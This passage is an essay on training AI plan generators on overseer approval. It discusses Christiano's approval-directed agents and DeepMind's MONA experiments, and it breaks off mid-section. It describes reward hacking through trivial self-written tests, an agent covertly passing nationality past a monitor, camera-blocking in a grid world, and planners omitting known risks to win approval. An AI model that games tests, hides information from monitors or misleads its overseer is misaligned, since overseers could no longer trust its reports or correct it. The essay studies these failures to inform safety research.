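# Approval-based training of AI plan generators and the pressure to make plans look acceptable

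## Planners, overseers and approval as a training signal

Approval-based training teaches an AI system, called the planner, to propose plans by rewarding it when an overseer rates its plans well. The overseer may be a person, a group or another AI model. It reads each proposed plan, rates, approves or rejects it, and decides whether the plan goes ahead. Approval here means the overseer's judgement of a plan before anyone has carried it out. The main alternative is outcome feedback, where the reward depends on the results of carrying out the plan.

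The choice between training on outcomes and training on approval matters for safety. Outcome training reinforces any method that produced a good-looking result, including methods no overseer would have accepted, whereas approval training reinforces whatever overseers accept. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent builds on the approval idea by taking the action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. MONA also builds on it, training each step only on that step's own reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be.

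### Proposing, judging and carrying out

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes this division of work most clearly. It splits up a job that much earlier thinking about AI risk had given to a single agent, one that holds its own goals, makes plans internally where nobody can read them, and then acts on them. In Drexler's proposal, generative models receive a goal as a prompt and write many different plans. Critics, independent of those models and of one another, compare the plans and help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a schedule and a budget, while monitors follow the results and send the plan back for revision. Most proposed plans are discarded, which Drexler treats as routine.

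Travel planning is a small example. A system suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one, and a booking tool makes the reservations. Drexler thinks this pattern best suits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which require coordinating many skills over time.

The model describes roles but gives little detail about which systems fill them. One very capable AI model could fill all of them, so the safety gain has to come from passing the plan to someone else in writing, not from the planner being weak. Two of Drexler's footnotes bear on how well that works. In one, he observes that whatever carries out a plan must be able to read it as instructions, and that people may be able to read it too (with caveats), so a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In the other, he suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model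 on people's ratings of its output, could fit models to their roles. Together, these ideas imply a judge who favours good explanations and whose ratings shape the planner.

One commenter on the essay argued that even if every component mostly does what people want, the system as a whole still pushes against it, and gave the scramble for larger budgets as an example. Another replied that the pressure works against deception, because every deceptive answer is logged and people stop using a model once they catch it. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on someone catching the deception.

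### Policy, reward and training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The learner has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the text it produces next. A reward is a number that scores an action, and the return is the total reward over a run of actions. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on one of the simplest methods, describes the core idea, which is that training makes actions more likely if they led to higher return and less likely if they led to lower return.

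A toy case makes the mechanism exact. Suppose a planner has only two ways of writing a proposal and uses the first with probability p. The overseer rates them r₁ and r₂. The average reward is then p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂, and a training step shifts the planner's log-odds of using the first version by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

The planner learns from the overseer only through the last bracket, so a fact about the plan that doesn't change the ratings doesn't change the planner. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the planner is evenly split between the two versions and shrinks towards zero as it comes to favour one of them. OpenAI warns of a similar effect in real training, where the policy becomes less random as it exploits rewards it has already found and can get stuck there when better options exist.

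### Choosing among plans and training on the verdicts

An overseer's ratings can serve for choosing a plan or for training the planner, and discussions of approval often run the two together.

In best-of-N sampling, the planner writes N plans, the overseer rates them all, and the plan with the highest rating goes ahead. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this procedure does not modify the underlying model. The planner's later plans therefore come from the same distribution as before, whatever ratings the overseer gave.

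Training on the verdicts adds a further stage. In rejection sampling, a close relative of best-of-N, the planner again writes N plans and the overseer again scores them, but the developers then fine-tune the planner on the winners, making similar text more likely. Policy-gradient methods get a similar effect by using the ratings directly. The planner thus acquires the overseer's preferences. A quirk in the ratings that would have changed a single choice among eight plans biases all the plans written after training, including plans for jobs the overseer has not seen yet. As a sensible control, Lambert suggests running the same fine-tuning on randomly picked outputs. If the overseer's picks do no better than random ones, the overseer (or the batch it had to pick from) gave no useful signal.

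Choosing the best of N candidates also carries a risk, because if the judge has a blind spot, a larger N makes it more likely that a candidate wins by falling into it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a different work from Lambert's of the same title, gives this warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already measured the effect, using one model as the imperfect judge and a second, fixed model as the standard of true quality. Under best-of-N, true quality followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Quality tended to rise and then fall more slowly with distance under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N.

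*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how hard a search a judge can support to the amount of data used to train the judge. A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human and compared pairs of answers to 1,000 chat prompts, with 300,000 pairs in the largest dataset. Much smaller models learned to imitate its preferences. The achievable gain in true quality grew roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K caps how far the policy may move from its starting point. This law fitted closely (R² between 97 and 99 per cent) both for picking the best of N answers and for tilting the policy itself.

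So searching harder stops helping once K passes about log M, and true quality may then stall or fall. More data helps very slowly. Under this law, doubling the gain requires multiplying log M by four, which for a judge trained on a thousand comparisons means a trillion. These were chat answers scored by another model, so the numbers should not be applied to people reading plans. The general shape seems likelier to transfer, since it requires little more than a fallible judge picking the best of many candidates.

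Later plans can also change without training, because a model that sees its judge's comments can adapt to the judge within a single session. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model play both author and judge of college application essays. The judge gave scores and written feedback, the author rewrote, and the loop ran five times. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above those of the human raters, who saw quality drop in the last round. A copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier exchange scored the essays much as the humans did, which suggests that the shared history caused the gap. The gap was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of that history, and it was smaller with GPT-4.

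The problem persists in stronger models. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code generation, found that even the latest models showed a considerable amount of the same behaviour when given faulty test cases as feedback. Extra training on such cases reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

An overseer who returns a plan with comments and asks for another try already applies some of the pressure that training would. The planner's adaptation to those comments ends with the session unless someone stores the exchange and shows it to the planner again, whereas a trained planner applies the overseer's preferences to every later job.

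### Reward hacking

Essays that please the judge while getting worse are a case of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an agent that achieves a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if the designer understood it. Under this definition, a designer may be content with reward hacking because they have not understood it.

They split reward hacking by the number of steps it needs, where a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. For example, a model that must write a program can check which test input it has received and print the expected answer without solving the problem. In multi-step reward hacking, the high return requires at least two steps together. If the same model writes the tests first, it can write correct but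 trivially easy tests, then a poor program that passes them. The model gains nothing from the easy tests when it writes them, and the poor program would fail proper tests.

Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2025), described the early move in such a scheme as an investment, in which the agent tampers now to collect high reward later. MONA scores each move only on what makes sense at that moment, so the agent gains nothing from the early tampering unless the overseer happens to like it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever provides the approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

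MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, and a planner writes a proposal and receives its rating in one step. A planner trained with MONA can therefore still learn to win approval by misleading the overseer. Developers usually fix reward hacking by changing the reward once someone notices the bad behaviour. This fix is unavailable for misleading proposals, because they win approval only when the overseer cannot tell that they are misleading.

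### A hospital moves its records

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new database overnight and have them available to the wards by morning. A planner writes the proposal, and an overseer, such as the hospital's head of IT, decides whether it goes ahead. If the move fails, staff will have to return to the old system using a procedure that nobody has tested. The planner knows the procedure is untested, in the sense that the test records are among the files it worked from and it would answer correctly if asked. Nobody asks, and the overseer sees only the written proposal.

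The planner could write several versions of the plan. A silent version accurately describes the move and states that staff will restore the old system if anything goes wrong. A candid version contains the same steps and adds that nobody has tried the restore. These two versions have the same chance of failure and would cause the same disruption on the wards if they failed, but the candid one gives the overseer more information. A cautious version is a different and safer plan, because it postpones the move for a week and first tests the restore on a copy of the records.

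Suppose the overseer gives the silent version an invented rating of 8, the cautious one 7 and the candid one 5. If the ratings are used only to choose a plan, the hospital runs the silent version tonight, but the planner is no more likely to write a plan like it next month. If the ratings also train the planner, and it was equally likely to write each version at the start, the first training step raises the probability of the silent version most, raises that of the cautious one slightly and lowers that of the candid one. The state of the restore procedure affects this calculation only through what the overseer read.

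Outcome feedback would not reliably fix this. If moves like this one go smoothly nineteen nights in twenty, the silent and candid versions earn identical rewards on those nights, and the untested restore does no harm until a move goes wrong.

The hospital's natural response is to have the overseer reject vague proposals, ask for more on what happens if the move fails, and approve fewer plans. A planner under training can satisfy that overseer by proposing to test the procedure for restoring the old system, or by writing a longer and more confident passage about the procedure while leaving it untested. Either might raise the rating, so it is unclear whether a stricter overseer gets safer plans or just plans that read better.

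## Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014 as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which picks the action it expects to bring about some outcome. *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that works for a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating r(a) that Hugh would give each available action a if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[r(a)]. The expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's rating.

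Hugh does not have to rate actions himself, because his long consideration is hypothetical. In the easiest version, Arthur contains a system that can assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language. For each action, Arthur uses this system to predict the score from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The designer can replace Hugh with a better overseer just by changing the description of the overseer in the question given to the system.

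Arthur carries out the actions it chooses, whereas a planner only proposes actions. The procedure still applies to planners because writing a proposal is an action that Hugh can rate.

### Ability, failure and stronger overseers

Christiano claims that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh caps the quality of the decisions, because Arthur acts only on choices that look good to both. When playing chess, Arthur picks the moves that Hugh would think are good, instead of the moves that are good, as a goal-directed program would. But the hypothetical Hugh can think for longer than would ever be practical for the real one, and he can use powerful computers and many assistants. He can also judge in finer detail, for instance by rating each choice about which line of play to explore next instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions and each one reflects that much thought, Christiano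 expects the whole system to be much smarter than Hugh.

In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that the overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, and nothing more. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it had to think. The overseer doesn't have to find out where the diamond is. Judging outcomes would require far more knowledge, since an overseer would have to evaluate whole futures.

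The hospital's head of IT does not meet this condition because she has read only the proposal, so even a careful rating from her can rest on less than the planner knows. Christiano recognises that the condition is demanding, and says a key question is whether people can use AI assistants to understand everything their AI systems understand.

Christiano's second claim is that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. Suppose Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions superficially. Arthur would then behave lackadaisically, and Hugh would soon notice, unless he "deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake". By contrast, a goal-directed agent with a badly specified goal works against its users and has reason to hide the problem from them. If Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected, Christiano thinks the only downside is that some of its intelligence goes to waste.

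The exception about concealment covers more cases than Christiano's wording suggests, because an overseer can approve of concealment without meaning to. The head of IT who rates the silent version above the candid one is reacting to a worrying sentence that only the candid version contains, and she never decided to reward silence. Graceful failure is plausible for mistakes that make an agent visibly lazy or clumsy, but much less plausible for mistakes that make its proposals more reassuring.

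The third claim is that the overseer can grow stronger along with the agent. Arthur can advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates, or serve as the overseer of a more powerful successor. Christiano thinks the early overseers need only approve of moving to stronger ones and recognise which changes are improvements. An approval-directed agent can also correct flaws in its own design if Hugh approves, so the designers commit to very little at the start. The second requirement is the weak point because, as with any other proposal, overseers can be misled by a persuasive case for a new overseer.

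### The bridge

Christiano's procedure doesn't specify how Hugh should rate actions, and one obvious method, giving the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, goes wrong. For example, Arthur might have to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

Driving across is the best action if the bridge is sound, and turning back is best if it isn't. Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for turning back, so it drives. The rule gives a needless detour and a fatal crossing the same rating of 0, so Arthur picks the action most likely to be best and gives no extra weight to the 1 per cent chance of a fatal crossing.

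Christiano offers two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to rate actions by what was sensible beforehand, so that Arthur earns a high rating for crossing only if it knows the bridge is safe. The other is to make ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for excessive caution.

Simple arithmetic gives the size of that small penalty. Let p be the chance of collapse, L the rating lost by driving onto a collapsing bridge, and c the rating lost by turning back from a sound one. Driving has an expected loss of pL and turning back an expected loss of (1 − p)c, so Arthur turns back only if

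c/L < p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 1/99. If the crash earns 0 and the correct choice earns 1, a needless detour must earn about 0.99 or more to keep Arthur from driving. He would still drive if it earned 0.9, a rating most people would consider generous.

Yes-or-no approval makes this harder, because the overseer can signal that one bad plan is much worse than another only through how often she rejects plans of each kind. Suppose she always approves a safe crossing and always rejects one that will end in collapse. She also approves turning back when the bridge is unsafe, but sometimes rejects it as overcautious when the bridge is sound. The same arithmetic applies, with the rate at which she rejects needless caution in place of c/L. If that rate is above about one in ninety-nine, an agent that maximises its chance of approval will drive across.

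She could avoid this by approving every cautious plan, but then the agent has no reason to attempt anything useful. That leaves Christiano's other remedy, which works with a simple yes or no. The overseer approves a plan only if it was reasonable given the agent's evidence, regardless of what she knows herself. To do this she has to know what that evidence was, and Christiano notes that rating well is easier if the overseer understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. She can't use this remedy if the planner leaves its doubts out of the proposal.

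### Real approval and reported approval

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and Christiano worried that this might reintroduce goal-directed behaviour, since Arthur might run a calculation with the goal of forecasting Hugh better. Christiano's answer is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly.

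The two designs behave differently where Hugh makes mistakes. An agent that maximises Hugh's reported approval, the rating he would actually give, may find and take actions that he would rate highly only because he doesn't understand them. The researcher Alex Turner objects on similar grounds to planners that aim at a grader's score. An agent that is approval-directed internally chooses each step by whether Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would disapprove of a search for proposals that he is likely to misjudge, so the agent never starts one. Another of Christiano's follow-ups, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, gives the example of an agent looking for unknown software flaws that would let it award itself maximal approval. An overseer with insight into the agent's thinking would disapprove of the search itself, whatever it found.

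In the hospital case, a planner that maximises reported approval compares the likely ratings of the silent and candid versions and writes the silent one. A planner that is approval-directed internally considers, while writing the plan, whether the head of IT would approve of leaving out the test records, and includes them because she would not. She may rate the finished document lower as a result.

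With internal approval, the agent may still take an action that Hugh, the overseer, overrates if it happens to come across one, and Hugh can misjudge an internal step as easily as an external one. For example, he might approve "Shorten the passage on recovery" because it looks like good editing. But his occasional errors do far less damage when no part of the agent is searching for them.

An approval-directed agent cannot choose every operation by working out whether Hugh would approve of it. A computer moves data between registers because the next instruction requires it, and working out whether Hugh would approve of each move would itself take more moves. Christiano accepts this and compares it with goal-directed programs, which don't choose their lowest-level operations by checking them against the goal either. At that level, the agent runs on code and simple heuristics that were chosen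 or learned because they tend to produce approved behaviour.

*Abstract approval-direction* describes the choice between the designs more precisely. Let V(a) be how good the overseer would consider action a on reflection. In one design, the system makes every internal decision so as to raise V for its final action. In the other, each internal decision i has its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the options for that decision alone. Christiano prefers the second where it is feasible. He suggests that backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's internal weights to improve its output, can be seen as a crude heuristic linking the two. If the heuristic is too crude to capture the details of each Vᵢ, the system may end up following the first design.

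Christiano didn't find the first design especially alarming. He argued that flaws in the agent's internal notion of pursuing a goal could not easily lead to bad actions, since bad actions would score badly. This is a fair answer if V is the overseer's considered view, formed with everything the agent knows, but a weaker one when the score comes from a person reading a proposal that the agent wrote.

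### Judging plans by the present overseer

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains the appeal of approval-direction by comparing it with an earlier idea about reward. A standard reinforcement learner predicts its future reward and acts to maximise it, so it has an incentive to hack the system that supplies it. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, a term that comes from the idea of directly stimulating one's own pleasure centres. An observation-utility agent avoids the problem by scoring future plans with its current utility function. It gains nothing by rewriting that function to give higher scores, because the current function scores the plan to rewrite it and gives that plan no extra value.

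If the function measures how much a human likes the plan, however, an agent that maximises that person's future evaluation has reason to deceive or pressure them, since a deceived person may give a very good evaluation. Demski calls this the hard problem. Approval-direction applies the earlier trick again by having the human judge individual actions as they come up. The overseer then judges a plan to brainwash them before they have been brainwashed, and generally won't approve it.

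The parallel explains why an approval-directed agent has no reason to change its overseer's standards. Approval direction gives less protection against plans that the present overseer misreads. In the hospital example, the head of IT's standards stay the same throughout, but the silent version still scores highest because she applies them to an incomplete description. Demski also questions whether anyone can trust the learned model of human evaluation, and how such a system could compete with one that plans ahead.

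Steven Byrnes discussed both problems in March 2026, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for building approval-directed agents. Roughly, a person works with copies of the current AI, the next AI learns from the result, and the cycle repeats. Byrnes doubts that any such algorithm would work very well, but he thinks the intuition about approval may still hold without one.

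Byrnes draws his evidence from human psychology. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he greatly admires someone, again called Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could win it later by tricking Hugh into believing he is honest. But the Hugh whom Alex imagines while making the plan is appalled by it now, so the plan looks bad to Alex and he drops it. The imagined Hugh has the same role as the present overseer in Demski's scheme. Byrnes attributes the effect to a hypothesised innate drive, Approval Reward, that gives people a burst of pleasure when they see themselves as someone their idol would admire. He hopes that an AI with a brain-like design could have something similar.

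The analogy establishes less than a plan for building such an AI, and Byrnes says openly that he has no such plan. He also grants that other motives may outvote the imagined Hugh, in which case Alex deceives the real one anyway. He restates Demski's two problems without claiming to solve them:

- No human could inspect the billions or trillions of small evaluations that a working AI would need, so a learned stand-in has to do it. The stand-in can diverge from the real overseer.
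- The stand-in brings the overseer's ignorance into the agent's own thinking. If the AI is inventing advanced nanotechnology and considers an idea in terms the overseer has never met, the overseer's imagined opinion of it is worthless.

Commenters on the post questioned both. One asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good, since the real Hugh never gets to object. This commenter also thought that people in fields where quality is hard to judge, such as philosophy and long-term strategy, seem to want the approval of actual colleagues more than that of imagined figures. Byrnes replied that rare cases are enough for his purpose, because if a few people sometimes work for imagined approval, then a brain can do it and he can study how. He believes that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the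 people they care about most will despise them for it.

Another commenter suspected that the drive is partly a proxy for long-term cooperation, because Hugh would turn hostile if he discovered the trick. On that view, Alex's honesty would depend on the chance of discovery, and that kind of honesty would be much less useful to copy. The commenter also asked whose approval an AI would come to value, since people seem to want approval from a whole group they identify with, and an AI might identify with other copies of itself. To address the problem of ignorance, they suggested rewarding the AI when a simulated human understands its explanations, and rejecting plans that rest on concepts the AI cannot explain.

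The question about drift seems to me the most serious of these, because Byrnes's analogy leaves out the real overseer just when she could notice a problem. Involving her again means training on her verdicts.

### What training on verdicts produces

Christiano's 2014 essay considers several ways to build Arthur. The one closest to current practice is to learn Hugh's approval from labelled examples. Christiano was least comfortable with this method and would not have wanted to use it in a high-stakes situation. *Concrete approval-directed agents* nevertheless develops a version of it, because a programmer could already write the code.

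One learner proposes an action, and 99 times in 100 the system carries it out without review. The rest of the time, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator, helped by more agents of the same kind, gives the first learner +1 or −1 based on whether the action seems good, and the second +1 or −1 based on whether the challenge was appropriate. As in MONA, each output receives only its own score. Both learners are trained to produce the outputs that score highest when the operator evaluates them.

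This learner is rewarded for how its proposal seems to the operator, and Christiano accepts that this gives it an incentive to manipulate her. The incentive applies only to proposals that a human sees, but those will be optimised in ways that can distort her judgement as she reads them. He reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. His main defence is that the challenger and the other assistants can rebut an attempted deception. They would not help against a threat to the operator, or against an attack on her computer that registered approval before anyone could object. He had earlier recommended passing each output through a slightly less intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because the stronger algorithms might implicitly communicate with the filter.

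There are good reasons to expect this sort of training to produce a planner that maximises reported approval. Christiano observes that trial and error adjusts a system's weights by working backwards from the desired output, so it inherently optimises outward behaviour. Two planners that write the same plan for different reasons get the same reward, and if the overseer has a blind spot, a planner that exploits it gets more.

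Demski makes a related point about teaching a system from labelled examples of bridge-building. The system could interpret "building a bridge" as "what the humans labelled as building a bridge", which will always match the training labels at least as well as the intended meaning. Adding negative examples can't solve this, because nobody can label the same example both ways. Similarly, "a plan the overseer approved" matches all of the overseer's verdicts, even where she was wrong and "a sound plan" would not match.

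But the planner won't necessarily learn the behavior that best fits the reward. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes outer alignment, which concerns whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces such a model. Here a failure of inner alignment could be helpful. A planner might learn to state known risks in its earlier training and keep doing so, because training can reinforce only what the planner tries. As in the toy case of two ways to write a proposal, training barely changes a planner that almost never writes the silent version. The pressure remains, but it has little effect until the planner writes misleading proposals often enough for them to be rewarded.

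In 2014, Christiano thought that a black-box search, which tests candidate agents only by their behaviour, would probably fail to produce approval-directed agents. Agents that maximised reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, and the designer would have no control over their internal workings. He later came to believe that powerful search, including the gradient-based training that produces today's models, could probably produce approval-directed agents, and he made it his priority either to handle this case or to understand exactly what stood in the way.

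An overseer could try to settle the matter by looking inside the planner. Hubinger expects that interpretability tools could plausibly catch a model that had learned a simple proxy for the intended objective, but would probably miss one that was actively trying to fool them. He suggests checking for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify, such as choosing outputs by a fixed standard rather than by their consequences. This would help with a planner that schemes about what happens after approval, but it would not obviously distinguish a planner whose fixed standard is "what the overseer would rate highly" from one whose standard is "what she would approve of if she knew what I know".

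I expect rating finished plans to produce the first of these planners when the overseer often makes the same mistake and the planner has a fair chance of discovering it. When she rarely makes mistakes, the two planners write similar plans and get similar ratings, so she cannot tell from the ratings which one she has trained. She could ask to see the planner's reasoning and rate that too, which comes closer to Christiano's internal approval. But the planner also writes its reasoning for her to read, so rating it gives the planner a reason to make it look acceptable as well.

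## MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Christiano described how an approval-directed agent should behave, but he did not fully trust the training methods that might produce one. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind took on the narrower problem of keeping an agent from learning harmful multi-step schemes, even when nobody can recognise those schemes. They presented their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

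"Myopic" means that each action is trained only on its own reward, and "non-myopic" means that this reward includes the overseer's forecast. In his notes to the AXRP interview with David Lindner, a member of the MONA team, Daniel Filan describes the target as a human's sense of whether an action is generally good.

Farquhar and colleagues motivate MONA with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game how strong it was. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins must be a good one, but most jobs have no such definition of success. If an agent earns a high reward with a strategy nobody understands, it may have found something people missed, or it may have reached a situation where the reward is wrong, and overseers often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues compare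 the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Much other research on oversight tries to widen that area by helping people judge more strategies, while MONA aims to keep the agent within the area experts already understand.

### From future reward to approval

At each step, an agent is in some state s, such as the text so far, and picks an action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to maximise the expected value of

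r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here r is the reward for a step, the subscripts count steps from the present one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The later terms give the agent a reason to take an unrewarding step now if that step raises later rewards, so training teaches the agent both to plan ahead and to tamper now for higher rewards later.

MONA removes the later terms, which amounts to setting γ to 0, and adds the overseer's approval of the present step:

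rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁).

The instantaneous reward rᴵ scores the step itself. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improved the prospects for the rest of the job. Without rᴬ, training would give the agent little reason to do anything whose benefits come later. Approval can reward such steps, but it relies on the overseer's foresight, not on anything the agent learned from results.

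Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With invented numbers, any set of correct tests gets a reward of 0.1, and the program then gets 1.0 against easy tests or 0.6 against thorough ones. Ordinary training (with γ = 1) uses the total reward to train the test-writing step. The total is 1.1 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, so easy tests become more common. MONA trains that step on its immediate reward, which is 0.1 either way, so it doesn't favour easy tests, and it favours thorough ones only if the approver gives credit for thoroughness.

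The approval can come from a hand-written rule, a model trained on human preferences or an AI judge. Because training can happen offline, it can also come from slow procedures such as a tournament or an entire research project. A single score can cover both rᴵ and rᴬ. The only firm constraint is that the approval should not depend on observing what the action led to.

### The incentives that remain

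Farquhar and colleagues state the safety claim as a theorem about incentives. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each action to the states it affects and from those states to rewards. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get more reward by setting that variable directly. An earlier result shows that this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through the variable, to a reward that counts in training.

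In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state and is trained on every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. MONA trains each action only on its instantaneous reward and its approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the present state, but no later states or rewards. Later rewards still train later actions.

The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it has no reason to use that action to make her easier to mislead later.

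The team acknowledges limits to the theorem. The theorem covers only what training rewards, so it cannot rule out a model that pursues a long scheme for other reasons. For example, if the developers have succeeded in giving the model a "character", it might pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. An agent might also take the first steps of a scheme because they happen to score well on their own, and then need to look only a step or two ahead to finish it.

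A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less reward. In a small decision problem that the team constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Because of such cases, the team could not prove in general that short-sighted training rules out a given class of reward hacks. The team considers accidental discovery much less dangerous than deliberate search, because schemes that look good but are harmful should be hard to find by luck. That is plausible, but how hard they are to find will vary from one job to another.

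### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent identical rewards in each environment to isolate the effect of short-sighted training. Only the ordinary agent's training credited an action with rewards from later steps.

In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received small programming problems, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles. It first wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test for validity and correctness, but deliberately not for how well the tests covered the problem. The model being trained then wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. The model was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it, so the team also told it that it was a bad programmer who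 should write an incorrect solution.

Over ten training runs for each method, the ordinary agents learned to write correct tests that were trivial to satisfy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Their programs scored well on those tests and badly on a held-out set of good ones. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, so a developer who saw only the training scores would have picked the worse agent. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

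The loan experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent read an invented loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten version alone. A second copy of the model penalised any mention of nationality there. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but the applicant's cash flow matched that decision only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored nationality, as instructed, would therefore lose reward.

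Across five runs, the ordinary agents learned to pass nationality through the rewritten text, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Their decisions scored higher than should have been possible without that information. To confirm the cause, the team changed only the nationality on each application, and the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents reached roughly the best score available without using nationality, and the same change did not affect them.

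An accident in the project suggests that the monitor's penalty was not what taught the ordinary agents to hide nationality. In one experiment, the team reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on covertly. The team's explanation is that the model was disposed not to mention nationality before training began, and that this shaped what it tried. The results are good evidence that an agent can learn to get information past a monitor, but weaker evidence that the monitor's pressure caused the concealment.

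The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box per episode. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with one box can score with both. The environment was simple enough for the team to compute the best behaviour for any planning horizon and to add random errors to the approval. The one-step agent never learned to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons did. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

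In the camera grid, approval came from a policy that already behaved as the designers wanted. The two language-model experiments had cruder approvers, but each lasted only two steps, and the team designed each to contain a tempting hack. It also built a fourth environment, a series of auctions between two agents, and expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so the environment showed no difference between the methods. The team attributes this to the learning set-up.

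The experiments support the claim that short-sighted training removes hacks that depend on later reward. None of them was designed to test whether the agent would learn to persuade its approver.

### When approval draws on outcomes

A developer might want to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking them against what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan environment. They simulated the loan decision instead of having a model rate each rewritten application. A frozen model read the application and made the decision, and the score of that decision became the approval. Training remained short-sighted, as MONA requires.

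The agent learned to hack again by carrying nationality into the rewritten text, and the frozen model responded to this signal although no one had trained it to. When the team changed the applicants' nationality, the decisions changed too.

The incentive diagram explains this result. The simulation adds a path from the agent's action, through the frozen model's decision, to the approval, so the agent has an incentive to influence that decision. MONA removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its later self, but not its incentive to cooperate with another model whose performance determined the approval.

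In a related test, the line between single-step and multi-step hacks was less clear. The team ran ordinary training with the same kind of frozen decision-maker to find out how much the original loan hack depended on the two steps adapting to each other. Early in training, the agent found a trick that needed little co-ordination between the steps, which makes it close to a single-step hack. Later it found a more rewarding trick that needed both steps.

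These findings bear on a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show overseers a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. The proposal targets sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a single-step hack, which MONA does not address. Showing the simulated outcome may well help with sycophancy, but it can also make multi-step hacks possible again. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to base approval on the overseer's own forecast and to improve the overseer's judgement by separate methods.

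### Six ways to build approval

The loan result shows that "approval" covers arrangements with very different incentives. Farquhar and colleagues list six of these arrangements, roughly from safest to least safe. Suppose the hospital's planner now works one step at a time, and the head of IT must rate each step of the move to the new database.

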